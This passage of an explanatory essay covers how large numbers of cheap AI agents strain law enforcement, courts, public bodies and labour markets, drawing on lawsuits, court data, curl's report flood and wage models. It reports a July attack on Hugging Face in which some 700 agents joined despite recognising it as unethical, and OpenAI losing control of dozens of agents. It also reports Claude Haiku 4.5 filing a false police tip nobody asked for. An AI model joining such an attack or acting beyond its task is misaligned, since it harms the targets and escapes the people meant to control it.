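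California's lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, is the clearest example so far. The state is suing two related defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, it argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and it rejects the idea that AI systems ran amok. On this view, a court doesn't have to decide what the agents intended or whether it could punish them. The state relies on a law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, both much older than AI agents.

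California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalties would total only $3.5 million. A court may count quite differently, since the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. Even so, the orders would probably matter more to the company than the penalties. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

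The case also shows how much work a single deployer can create for law enforcement. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after losing control of its agents. It has since acknowledged more than 80 such losses of control to investigators, and had publicly disclosed 27. The state accuses it of obstructing the investigation by handing over little beyond public documents and redacted messages. The first page of the complaint lists nine government lawyers, and there is no verdict yet.

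Penalties must also grow with the number of agents if they are to deter deployers. If a company runs 10,000 agents and each commits one offence, the company collects the gain from all 10,000, so a fine of ten times the gain from one offence would be a trivial expense. A penalty for each offence solves this, provided that someone can count the offences.

None of this helps with a deployer nobody can find. In the example, if ten million agents belonged to 1,000 known companies, the authorities could bring a case against every company every year, but if they belonged to ten million anonymous people, the chance of punishment would still be 2 percent. Illegal robocallers are already closer to the second case. Research cited by the Congressional Research Service suggests that a large share of illegal calls, perhaps most, comes from abroad. Rules that attach an identity to each agent might make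 deployers easier to trace, but those with the most to hide are the least likely to comply.

### Supervise the companies in between

If deployers are hard to reach, regulators can go to the companies those deployers depend on, as the FCC did with phone providers. The companies that run the leading AI models can see what their customers' agents are doing and close an account in minutes.

The way phone companies trace illegal calls is a model of how this could work. When investigators find an illegal campaign, an industry group asks the company that delivered the calls which company passed them on, then asks that second company the same question, and so on back to the source. Each company has 24 hours to answer. One that refuses risks losing its place in the FCC's database and with it nearly all its business. Lingo Telecom had a business to protect, unlike Kramer, and agreed to pay $1 million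 and check its customers more carefully. The FCC had to refer Kramer's unpaid $6 million fine to the Justice Department.

There are thousands of phone providers in the United States but only a handful of leading AI developers, so supervision ought to be easier for AI. The FCC keeps finding new gaps in its supervision of phone providers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers. Supervising so few AI developers would leave fewer gaps, at least among agents that run on the developers' own machines.

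Open models leave a much bigger gap than any phone company does. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see what they do with it or close their accounts. By Li's estimates, the same chips could run at least 11 times as many agents on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the leading models. Supervising only the developers of the most capable models could therefore miss most agents. Owners of large data centres could still watch for suspicious customers, but they generally know less about what an agent is doing than the developer who serves the model. Some deployers will also own their chips.

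### Build agents that refuse

A different approach is to stop relying on punishment. In a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed that developers build "law-following AI", agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the person they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates and examines the proposal, traces it to the law on human agents, such as employees and brokers, which assumes that they have their own duty to obey the law. An employer who wants to break the law therefore needs an employee willing to take the risk, and many will refuse, but a deployer whose agents do whatever they are told doesn't have that obstacle.

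This directly addresses the tipping problem, because an agent that refuses on principle to break the law doesn't start offending when the police are busy. In the example with ten million actors and 1,000 cases a year, suppose that a share $s$ of the agents are not law-following and behave like the original actors. As long as $s$ is below 20 percent, their stubborn offenders commit fewer than 10,000 offences and order can last, though it could still collapse after a shock. To rule that out, the authorities would have to be able to cope even if all these agents offended, so $s$ must be below 0.1 percent.

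At least 99.9 percent of agents would then have to be law-following, and for a billion agents the figure rises to 99.999 percent. Open models make this hard, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Society also cannot count on customers to insist on safe agents. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni once predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this prediction has not come true.

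Developers also have to make the refusals reliable. The agents in the July attack recognised that it was unethical and joined anyway, so teaching a model the rules isn't enough.

The law itself also gives no clear answer in some cases. Many offences depend on what the offender intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that such concepts don't transfer easily to AI systems. It also warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI, and that lawmakers did not write existing laws with the small decisions of billions of agents in mind. For example, ten million agents could each file a lawful complaint on the same day.

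Law-following AI is a demanding standard, and adopting it means accepting part of the argument from numbers. Ordinary people sometimes speed, exaggerate an expense claim or copy a film, and societies manage. An agent that did these things as often as people do would be no worse than a human in a one-to-one comparison, but it would not meet the law-following standard.

### Give the police AI too

If cheap agents can commit offences, they can also investigate them, so $K$ might grow as fast as $N$. Phone companies already use software, often based on AI, to look for suspicious patterns, such as one number making many calls in a short time or the same caller ID appearing in several places at once. Some apps answer scam calls with recorded messages that waste the caller's time.

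Blocking callers and wasting their time reduces the gain $G$ rather than raising the chance of punishment. In the example, a filter that removed 90 percent of the gain from each offence would make even a 2 percent chance of punishment enough to deter. The filter needs no trial, and it works on callers nobody can identify. But if each attempt costs almost nothing, the caller can respond by making ten times as many attempts.

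AI detection can also produce many false accusations when it screens large numbers of actors. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the 50,000 offenders among ten million actors and wrongly accuses only 1 percent of the innocent. It would flag 45,000 offenders and 99,500 innocent actors, so more than two thirds of its accusations would be false. Phone companies therefore have good reason to respond to a suspicious pattern with a warning label or a closer look rather than an automatic block. Someone still has to sort the real cases from the rest before anyone is fined.

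Punishment takes several steps, and the slowest one sets $K$. If software flags 100,000 offences but investigators can look into only 10,000 and prosecutors can take on only 1,000, $K$ is 1,000. AI could also speed up investigators and prosecutors, for instance by sorting evidence and drafting documents, but some steps are slow because the law protects the accused. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue fines by eight votes to one, but ruled that anyone who refuses to pay must have the option of a jury trial before the government can collect, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). Illegal callers fined by the FCC would keep that option even if an AI system identified a million of them in an afternoon.

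## Could courts, agencies and other public bodies handle the volume?

If a million illegal callers each asked for a jury trial, courts would have to hold the trials one after another in a limited number of courtrooms. Tax offices, planning departments, journals and employers also handle requests one at a time. Most of those requests are legal, and a large enough increase in them could overwhelm these institutions.

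### How a queue gets out of hand

In the simplest model of a queue, requests reach an office at random moments, some take longer than others, and the office deals with them in order. Let $\mu$ be the number of requests it can handle in a day and $\lambda$ the number that arrive. As long as $\lambda$ is smaller than $\mu$, a request spends an average of

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

days in the system, from arrival to answer. For an office that can handle 100 requests a day, the formula gives these results:

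| Arrivals a day | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days |
| 90 | 0.1 days |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 99.9 | 10 days |
| 200 | No limit: the backlog grows by 100 a day |

If arrivals rise 10 percent, from 90 a day to 99, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion becomes ten times as long. At 200 arrivals a day, the office never catches up. After 30 days it has a backlog of 3,000 requests, and anyone who applies then waits a month. Even if arrivals fell back to 90 the next day, the office could clear only ten old requests a day, so clearing the backlog would take about 300 days.

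Public bodies have kept up with requests in large part because making one takes effort. Someone with a complaint has to find the right form, learn the rules and write something coherent, and many people give up. Professional help costs too much for small disputes. American lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, and a common dispute costs between $2,754 and $6,370, according to *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025). Nobody designed the effort as a filter, but it discourages trivial requests, along with valid ones from people who are short of time, money or education.

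The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI has removed this limit. Their first example in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many people were sending it AI-written stories. The magazine was receiving about five times its usual number of submissions, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a study of American courts. Schneier and Sanders see the same thing happening to newspapers, academic journals, lawmakers, courts and employers.

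So far, AI has mostly saved people the work of writing requests and complaints to public bodies. A person still decides to make each one and sends it. An agent can also look for grounds to complain, submit the form and chase up the reply.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best measurements come from the US federal courts, where people may sue without a lawyer. For about two decades, roughly 11 percent of non-prisoner civil cases involved someone representing themselves. Shah and Levy found that the share was 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, 79 percent above that average.

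The whole rise came from plaintiffs without lawyers, as the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task at the start is to set out the facts clearly. Patent and securities cases, which need long expert work, hardly changed. The number of cases brought with lawyers did not fall, so many of the new plaintiffs probably would not have sued before.

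Timing alone is weak evidence of AI use, so Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 66 of the 800 since then. The flagged share reached 18 percent in early 2026. The sample contains too few complaints from people without lawyers, so their rate of AI use may be higher than these figures.

A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), scored complaints on three features of writing style and flagged those above a threshold set using complaints from before ChatGPT. Among complaints written without a court template, the share flagged rose by 13.9 percentage points. The flagged complaints came disproportionately from people whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample, which is evidence against the theory that a few serial litigants are using AI to file large numbers of suits.

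Critics think the economy and politics deserve more of the blame for the rise in filings. According to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debts grew. In 2025, federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers also cut back. According to the response, self-represented filings grew 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, around the last big recession. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts gives a much lower figure, nearly 13 percent for 2007 to 2013, and adds that nobody has proved AI caused any of the new filings.

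Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved it either. But the recent increase is well above both recession figures, and it appears in all but six states. The Georgetown response also objects that the detector's published benchmark did not include legal text. The detector raised only one false alarm on the 800 older complaints, which partly answers this objection. If it misses some AI writing, the true share is higher. AI probably explains a substantial part of the increase, though these data can't show how much.

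Each case also creates more work. Every motion, order or scheduled hearing adds an entry to the court's record. A self-represented case used to produce an average of 16.9 entries in its first 180 days, and by the second quarter of 2025 it produced 23.3. Together with the increase in cases, this raised the total number of entries per court by 158 percent. Opposing lawyers have to respond to many of these filings. Colbert (2026), in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, describes working at a defence firm in Minneapolis as complaints grew longer and motions more frequent, many of them professional-looking but legally unsound.

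Federal courts can't easily expand. Congress sets the number of judges and last approved a large increase in 1990. The judiciary's current guidance also bars judges from using AI to draft opinions.

Yet the courts have not slowed down. About the same share of self-represented cases end within 180 days as before the pandemic. If the courts had been close to capacity and each case still took as much of a judge's time, the queue formula would predict much longer waits. Perhaps the courts had slack, judges now spend less time on each case, or the delays will appear in cases filed after the data end. For now, this is good evidence that institutions can absorb more than the formula predicts. But it comes from an increase of 79 percent, while the capacity to run agents recently grew by 360 percent in a single year.

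### Requests, objections and applications

In Britain, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds, usually for free. The regulator for most of the country, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published advice in May 2026 because authorities were receiving more requests written with AI, and more complicated ones. Some misquote the law, according to ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies* describes others that are very long and repetitive, or that contain demands meant for a different body. Markson's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports record numbers of requests to government departments. Evidence of AI's role comes mainly from the staff who read the requests, and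 they may misjudge whether AI wrote them.

Scotland has firmer numbers. The Scottish Information Commissioner (2026) reports that appeals from people unhappy with an authority's answer to an information request rose from 593 in one year to 1,084 in the next. Two applicants sent 120 of these appeals within two months, about a quarter of the increase, and the Commissioner's office had evidence that AI had written all 120. The office closed these cases before they reached an investigator.

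The evidence for other institutions is thinner. A British service called Objector was selling AI-written objections to planning applications for £45 in November 2025, according to the Guardian, but figures for how many such objections councils receive are hard to find. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that job applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 percent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. AI tools help people apply for dozens of jobs at once, although a weak job market also makes people apply more often.

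In October 2025, arXiv, the main site where computer scientists post papers before publication, stopped taking computer science survey articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because AI had made them so quick to produce. The work of screening these papers now falls to journals and conferences, which are also flooded with submissions.

An agent may also send something nobody asked for. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who learned of it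 only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted.

A sensible person would not have sent that tip, so the incident falls outside the assumption that agents behave as well as people. The tip did not harm the investigation. But the same instructions could have produced thousands of tips if they had run in thousands of sessions, and detectives would then have depended on the spam filter to let the genuine ones through.

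### When the requests are good

AI-written requests can remain a problem even as the writing improves, though much of the alarm is about bad ones. The recent history of curl, a free program for transferring data, is a strong example. Curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with perhaps thirty billion copies installed. A small team maintains it and used to pay bounties to people who reported security flaws.

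During 2025, junk reports written with AI began to arrive in large numbers. In slides for a talk, Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that they made up 30 to 70 percent of submissions, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Banning offenders did little good, because they could open a new account the next day. The project ended its bounty programme at the start of February 2026.

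The junk reports then almost disappeared, but the workload rose. Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every security report now involves AI and that most are very good. About 15 or 16 percent describe a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024, and a growing share of the rest identify ordinary bugs. An informal poll on social media brought similar accounts from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel.

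By the middle of the year, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, more than one a day, according to posts collected under Stenberg's *ignore the slop*. For each serious report, the team has to verify the claim, judge how dangerous the flaw is, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation. Stenberg, who normally works 50 hours a week on curl, was working more than ever, and his wife told him she was worried. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to rest, as curl (2026) announced. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get help.

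This is close to a pure case of the argument from numbers, because the reports are about as good as those competent people used to send, but there are far more of them. A maintainer can reject a silly report in minutes, but a correct one can take much longer to deal with, so better reports can mean more work.

The reports also do a lot of good. Every confirmed report lets maintainers fix a flaw in software that billions of people use, and criminals could have found the same flaw with the same tools. A project with more money could hire more maintainers and benefit from the large number of reports. Curl struggles because the effort needed to find flaws has fallen much faster than the effort needed to deal with them.

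### Rules that count heads

Procedures that depend on how many people want something are easier to defeat. A petition to the British Parliament gets a government response at 10,000 signatures, and at 100,000 Parliament considers it for debate. Signing requires giving a name and postcode and clicking a link in an email, and an agent can do all of this.

People flooded a public agency with fake comments before capable AI agents existed. In 2017 the FCC, which regulates communications in the US, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Of these, 8.5 million came from a campaign paid for by the broadband industry, whose contractors used people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old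 student who opposed the repeal used simple software to send another 7.7 million under invented names.

The FCC repealed the rules anyway, and it did not have to follow the majority. Agencies in this kind of proceeding must respond to significant arguments, but a million copies of one argument need only one response. That gave the FCC some protection from crude software. But agents could write a million comments that each make a slightly different point, and a person or program would have to read them all to find out which points are new.

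Elections are much better protected because officials keep a register of voters, and AI agents can't vote. This could change if people came to believe that some AI systems had minds and deserved political rights. In their essay on digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom see a conflict between giving every mind an equal vote and allowing unrestricted copying, because power would pass to whoever made the most copies.

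Suppose AI agents can vote and a candidate is losing 48 to 52 among a million voters. The gap is 40,000 votes, so adding 40,001 copies of an agent loyal to the candidate would win the election. The copies would fit on about 700 chips at the 57.5 agents per chip that NVIDIA measured for an open model. A human party can't create voters on demand, because its supporters' children have to grow up before they can vote.

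A society in this position would have to limit either the copying or the votes. It could make all copies of one mind share a single vote, which would remove the incentive to copy. But two copies that had lived apart for ten years might have little in common except their shared past, and each would have half the say of anyone else. The society could instead make each new copy wait before it could vote. Every copy would eventually be treated as a full citizen, but anyone willing to wait could still gain votes by copying.

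### Why spam did not sink email

Email is the most encouraging precedent. Sending a message costs almost nothing, and for years most of the world's email was spam. By some estimates nearly half still is, yet most people see little spam. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of it.

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed bringing back the effort of sending mail by making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. This would hardly matter for one message, but a million would take a lot of computing time. In the end, email providers controlled junk mail mainly with filters. Providers can learn from the complaints of huge numbers of users, and they judge the sender's history as well as the text.

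Filtering is also easier for email than it would be for a court. Nearly all spam is worthless to the person who receives it, and little is lost if a filter hides the occasional newsletter. But a court that discarded one valid claim in a hundred unread would wrong each of those claimants. Even a perfect filter would not have helped curl, because the reports that exhausted its team were the ones worth reading.

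Many of the new lawsuits may have merit too. Shah and Levy report that among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900. The share of cases that settled rose slightly, from 20 to 23 percent, and the share that judges dismissed rose from 60 to 63 percent. If easier filing had mainly attracted hopeless claims, the share of dismissals should have risen more. Some defendants may have settled just to be rid of a lawsuit, but hundreds more people each quarter probably got something they were owed.

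Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6 percent of the others. The two studies are compatible, because one compares all self-represented cases over time and the other compares recent complaints with each other. People who turn to AI may also have weaker cases or less experience to begin with. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court were already losing 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

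AI gives some people without lawyers a better chance in court and gets others into trouble. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* quotes someone who has seen better pleadings in employment cases. It also counts more than a dozen lawsuits in which judges warned or penalised plaintiffs because their AI-written briefs cited fake or misstated precedents. Despite the extra work, Colbert thinks a court may hear some people's claims only because they used templates and AI. Slaughter and May's *AI-generated DSARs* makes a similar point about information requests, which some people used to find hard to write. Schneier and Sanders point out that rich people have always been able to pay someone to write for them.

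So part of the growth in the effective population is people who already had a right to an answer but had never managed to ask. A backlog of their claims is a problem for the office, but the old queue was shorter partly because injustices went unrecorded.

### Defences at the door

An office that can't keep up has four main defences: charging for requests, checking that a person is making them, limiting how many each person can make, and using AI to sort them.

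A fee can discourage requests as the effort of making them once did, and it does not shrink as AI improves. At $20 a request, someone with 10,000 complaints would pay $200,000. But a moderate fee may not be enough. Suing in federal court costs $405, about twice the typical state court fee, and the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled anyway. A higher fee would keep out poor people first. Federal courts can waive the fee for them, but the more waivers a court grants, the less the fee reduces the volume.

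A deposit that the office returns for good requests could deter honest people, even though it sounds fairer. At curl, only about 15 percent of reports turn out to be real vulnerabilities. If the project kept a $20 deposit for all the rest, reporters would lose an average of $17 per report, and many volunteers would stop looking. To keep them, the project would have to refund honest mistakes as well, and somebody would have to decide which mistakes were honest.

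Requiring proof that a person is behind a request would have stopped the Philadelphia tip and the student's 7.7 million invented commenters. It would not stop people who use AI in their own names, as most of the new plaintiffs presumably do. People can also lend their identity to an agent or have it stolen, as happened to those whose names appeared on the broadband industry's comments. Identity checks also exclude people without documents, and police who required identification for murder tips would lose witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

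If a website blocked all automated visitors instead, it would also shut out people who rely on an agent because of a disability or because they don't speak the language well. Agentic bots already make 57.4 percent of web requests, according to Cloudflare figures reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, and some of them are doing tasks for people.

Limits on the number of requests are more precise. The Scottish Information Commissioner's policy now lets the office hold back an applicant's extra cases until it has resolved others. In a poll, 85 percent of people with an opinion supported some control on large volumes of AI requests. The bookkeeping firm's agents lodge 50 objections for each of 200 customers, so a limit of five open objections per customer would cut the tax office's immediate load from 10,000 objections to 1,000.

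Such a limit fails if people can easily get new identities, which is why bans failed at curl. It also doesn't help if a million different people each ask once. It does the most harm to those with good reasons to ask often, such as journalists and advice charities. Limits on groups are riskier still. ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* lists a group using AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign as one sign that a request may be vexatious, and so open to refusal. That description could fit a hundred neighbours who want to know about the same incinerator as well as an organised attempt to paralyse a council.

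AI triage is the only one of the four options that raises capacity instead of turning people away, and the only one that could plausibly grow as fast as the number of agents. Suppose software settles 120 of the 200 requests the office receives each day. The staff can easily handle the other 80, with an average time of 0.05 days per request. Shah and Levy suggest that federal judges could be allowed to use AI, or that a new lower court could handle the simplest cases mostly with AI.

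The software would have to be accurate, however, and curl's experience is a reason for caution. In May 2026 someone ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos on curl's code, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the maintainers accepted one after hours of checking. Schneier and Sanders favour using AI to handle incoming requests but don't expect the recipients ever to win outright, since senders can use AI too. Errors would fall hardest on people in unusual circumstances. If many offices relied on the same model, they might all turn away the same person, as happened to some applicants in the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues.

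Public bodies usually have to let people challenge a decision, and those challenges bring the queue back. If the software rejects all 120 of the requests it settles and each rejected applicant can ask for a human review, the staff can keep up only if fewer than 20 applicants a day, or one in six, ask for one. Few people appeal when it takes an evening of their own time, but an agent could automatically appeal every rejection for them.

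## What does economic theory say happens to wages when workers can be copied?

Cheap agents make extra work for courts and tax offices, but they give employers a large supply of competent workers who can start at once. This helps anyone who needs work done, but it may hurt the people who do that work now, even if no agent is better at it than they are.

Economists usually study this case by assuming that a machine can do everything a worker can, equally well. When Epoch AI tested models in November 2026, none met the company's standard for its employees, so for most jobs this is still an assumption about the future.

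### More workers, same machines

A standard description of an economy is the Cobb-Douglas production function,

$$Y = A\,K^{0.35}L^{0.65}.$$

Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is labour, $A$ is the level of technology, and $K$ is capital, such as buildings, machines and roads (not enforcement capacity). The exponents mean that 35 percent of income goes to the owners of capital and 65 percent to workers.

In a competitive market, employers keep hiring until one more hour of work costs as much as it adds to output. The wage $w$ therefore equals the derivative of output with respect to labour:

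$$w = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = 0.65\,A\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{0.35}.$$

Wages depend on how much capital there is per worker. For example, a tenth cook in a kitchen with two stoves adds less to the kitchen's output than the second did.

If agents are perfect substitutes for people, an agent's work counts towards $L$ in the same way as a person's. If agents multiply total labour by $n$ while capital and technology stay fixed, the wage is multiplied by $n^{-0.35}$. Doubling labour therefore cuts the wage by about 22 percent ($2^{-0.35} \approx 0.78$), and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 55 percent ($10^{-0.35} \approx 0.45$). Wages here are measured in units of output, so these falls already allow for goods becoming cheaper. A doubling is plausible, since the chips shipped through 2027 could run enough agents on a cheap open model to match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

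### Why wages usually recover

Capital doesn't stay fixed, because extra workers make it more valuable. The return on capital in the same model is

$$R = 0.35\,A\left(\frac{L}{K}\right)^{0.65},$$

so ten times as much labour makes each machine earn about 4.5 times as much as before. Investors respond by building more machines until the return is back to normal. That happens when capital has also grown tenfold, and by then $K/L$ and the wage are back where they started. In the ordinary model, then, a larger population doesn't make workers permanently poorer.

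But wages can take a long time to recover. Suppose agents double total labour every year for five years while capital grows 10 percent a year. There would then be 32 times as much labour but only 1.6 times as much capital, and wages would be about 65 percent lower. Even if the number of agents then stopped growing, capital would need another 31 years at the same pace to return wages to their original level. High returns would speed up investment, and agents could help build the new capital. Still, Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks a lag of this kind is plausible, because the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, faster than anyone could double the American railway network.

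Copying may also keep wages from recovering. In the ordinary model, a new factory has to compete for a limited number of people, which pushes up their pay. If its owner can staff it with more agents instead, human pay stays where it was.

### The price of an agent as a ceiling

No employer has a reason to pay a person more for a task than an agent would charge for doing it equally well. If $c$ is the price of an hour of an agent's time and $h$ is the number of hours it needs for what a person does in one, then

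$$w \le h\,c.$$

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, while GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10. If an engineer earns $60 an hour, the formula for fixed capital implies that a tenfold rise in labour would cut that pay to $27, though enough new capital would restore it to $60. But if an agent does an hour's debugging for $10, the engineer can't get more than $10 an hour for debugging, however much capital there is. Any higher pay has to come from parts of the job that agents can't do.

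The ceiling also falls over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling five- to tenfold a year. If the price of an agent's working hour fell at the same rate, the $10 job would cost $1 to $2 a year later.

The effect of agents on wages depends on their market price, which can be well above the cost of running them. In the model with fixed capital, labour would have to grow about 167-fold before wages in general fell from $60 to $10. If there are only enough chips for a tenfold increase, employers will want far more agents at $10 than exist, and will bid the price up towards $27. The owners of the chips or the models then keep the difference between the price and the running cost. Wages therefore depend on the number of agents while hardware is scarce, and on the cost of producing agents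 once it is plentiful.

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models how machines that can replace people limit human wages. At first computers are expensive and do only the few jobs that suit them best. Each job makes the others more valuable, so human wages rise with the economy. Once machines are cheap enough to replace people in general, investors keep adding them until an extra machine worker earns no more than any other computer. From then on, human wages fall about as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumes halve every two years, while the economy grows 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent.

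Two centuries of rising wages are therefore weaker evidence against a later fall than they seem. Hanson's model predicts both.

### Does scarce computing power protect workers?

The economics blogger Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better than they are at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you do best by specialising in whatever you give up least to do. Computing power is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

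For example, suppose an agent can write ten reports an hour and a person can write one. Suppose also that the same hour of computing could instead go into drug research worth $1,000. Each report the agent writes then means giving up $100 of research, so a person who charges $90 a report will get the work despite being ten times slower.

This is a good argument, and it uses the same ceiling. The $100 is the price of an agent's time in its best alternative use. Smith and the pessimists disagree about how high that price will stay.

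As computing power grows, its owners run out of $1,000 uses and turn to less valuable ones. Once the best remaining use is worth $20 an hour, the person can charge no more than $2 a report. Better software has the same effect. If an agent comes to need only a tenth as much computing power, that power must become ten times as valuable to keep the ceiling from falling. At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found, computing power would have to become at least five times as valuable every year to keep wages up. New uses might raise its value that fast for a year or two, but ten years of such growth would multiply it nearly ten million times. Scarcity can therefore protect wages for long only if agents stop getting cheaper.

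Barnett accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it implies anything about living standards. People can nearly always find work if they accept low enough pay, and trade can leave both sides better off while one earns too little to buy food.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, points out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country often produces both goods and sets their prices. With enough computing power, AI would be like the large country and do some of nearly every important kind of work. Jobs would then not divide neatly between AI and people, which is the easiest way to picture Smith's argument. People who did the same work as AI would earn the value of the computing power they saved.

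Restrepo still expects wages to stay above zero, because in his model the computing power needed for each task falls only to a fixed minimum, and computers never run out of useful work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading the model as a formal version of the idea that even a superior AI would gain from trading with people. Nobody knows what the minimum is, so the model can't predict whether an engineer would earn $50 an hour or 50 cents.

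### Work that agents can't do, or that people don't want them to do

The ceiling on wages applies only to tasks that an agent can do. Human pay for other tasks might stay high, but workers who lose their old jobs will also compete for that work.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. They divide all work into tasks, rank the tasks by how much computing they need, and assume machines take over the least demanding first. Automation tends to raise wages by making the economy more productive, but also to lower them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment helps workers by making capital more plentiful relative to labour.

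Wages can turn suddenly from rising to falling. In one example, there are ten units of capital for every worker, and a unit of capital does as much as a worker on any task that machines can do. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, begin to fall sharply at about 83 percent, and have lost about 85 percent of their value by 91 percent. Only people can do the remaining 9 percent of tasks, but there are too many people for that work to pay well.

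Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
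| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The dates depend on assumed speeds, so they are not forecasts. The table does show that wages can collapse even without full automation, and that they can recover if enough hard tasks are left. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation in an AGI scenario could greatly benefit workers, though society would give up a growing share of its output.

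Some jobs may stay human because people prefer a human to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even if machines could do everything. Restrepo questions whether patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have a system that never tired, had perfect knowledge of them and matched the best therapists in the world. Still, he thinks hospitality, live performance and much other work may stay in human hands because computing power will be used for more important work. Pay in those jobs couldn't stay above the cost of the computing power needed to do them, because someone would then automate them.

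If buyers specifically want a human, computing power doesn't cap wages, which depend instead on how much buyers spend on human services. Hanson gives an example in which workers' share of income falls from 25 percent to 5 percent, with the remaining 5 percent all earned from services that only people can provide. If this happened overnight, wages would fall by 80 percent. But the economy would then double every 27 months, so wages would return to their old level within five or six years and keep rising. Wages would recover this way only if buyers kept spending 5 percent of their income on human services as they got richer. That depends on their tastes, which economic theory doesn't determine.

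Wages can even rise when the economy no longer needs people at all, as Trammell explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. It is enough that people and machines still help each other somewhat. A simple production function with this property is

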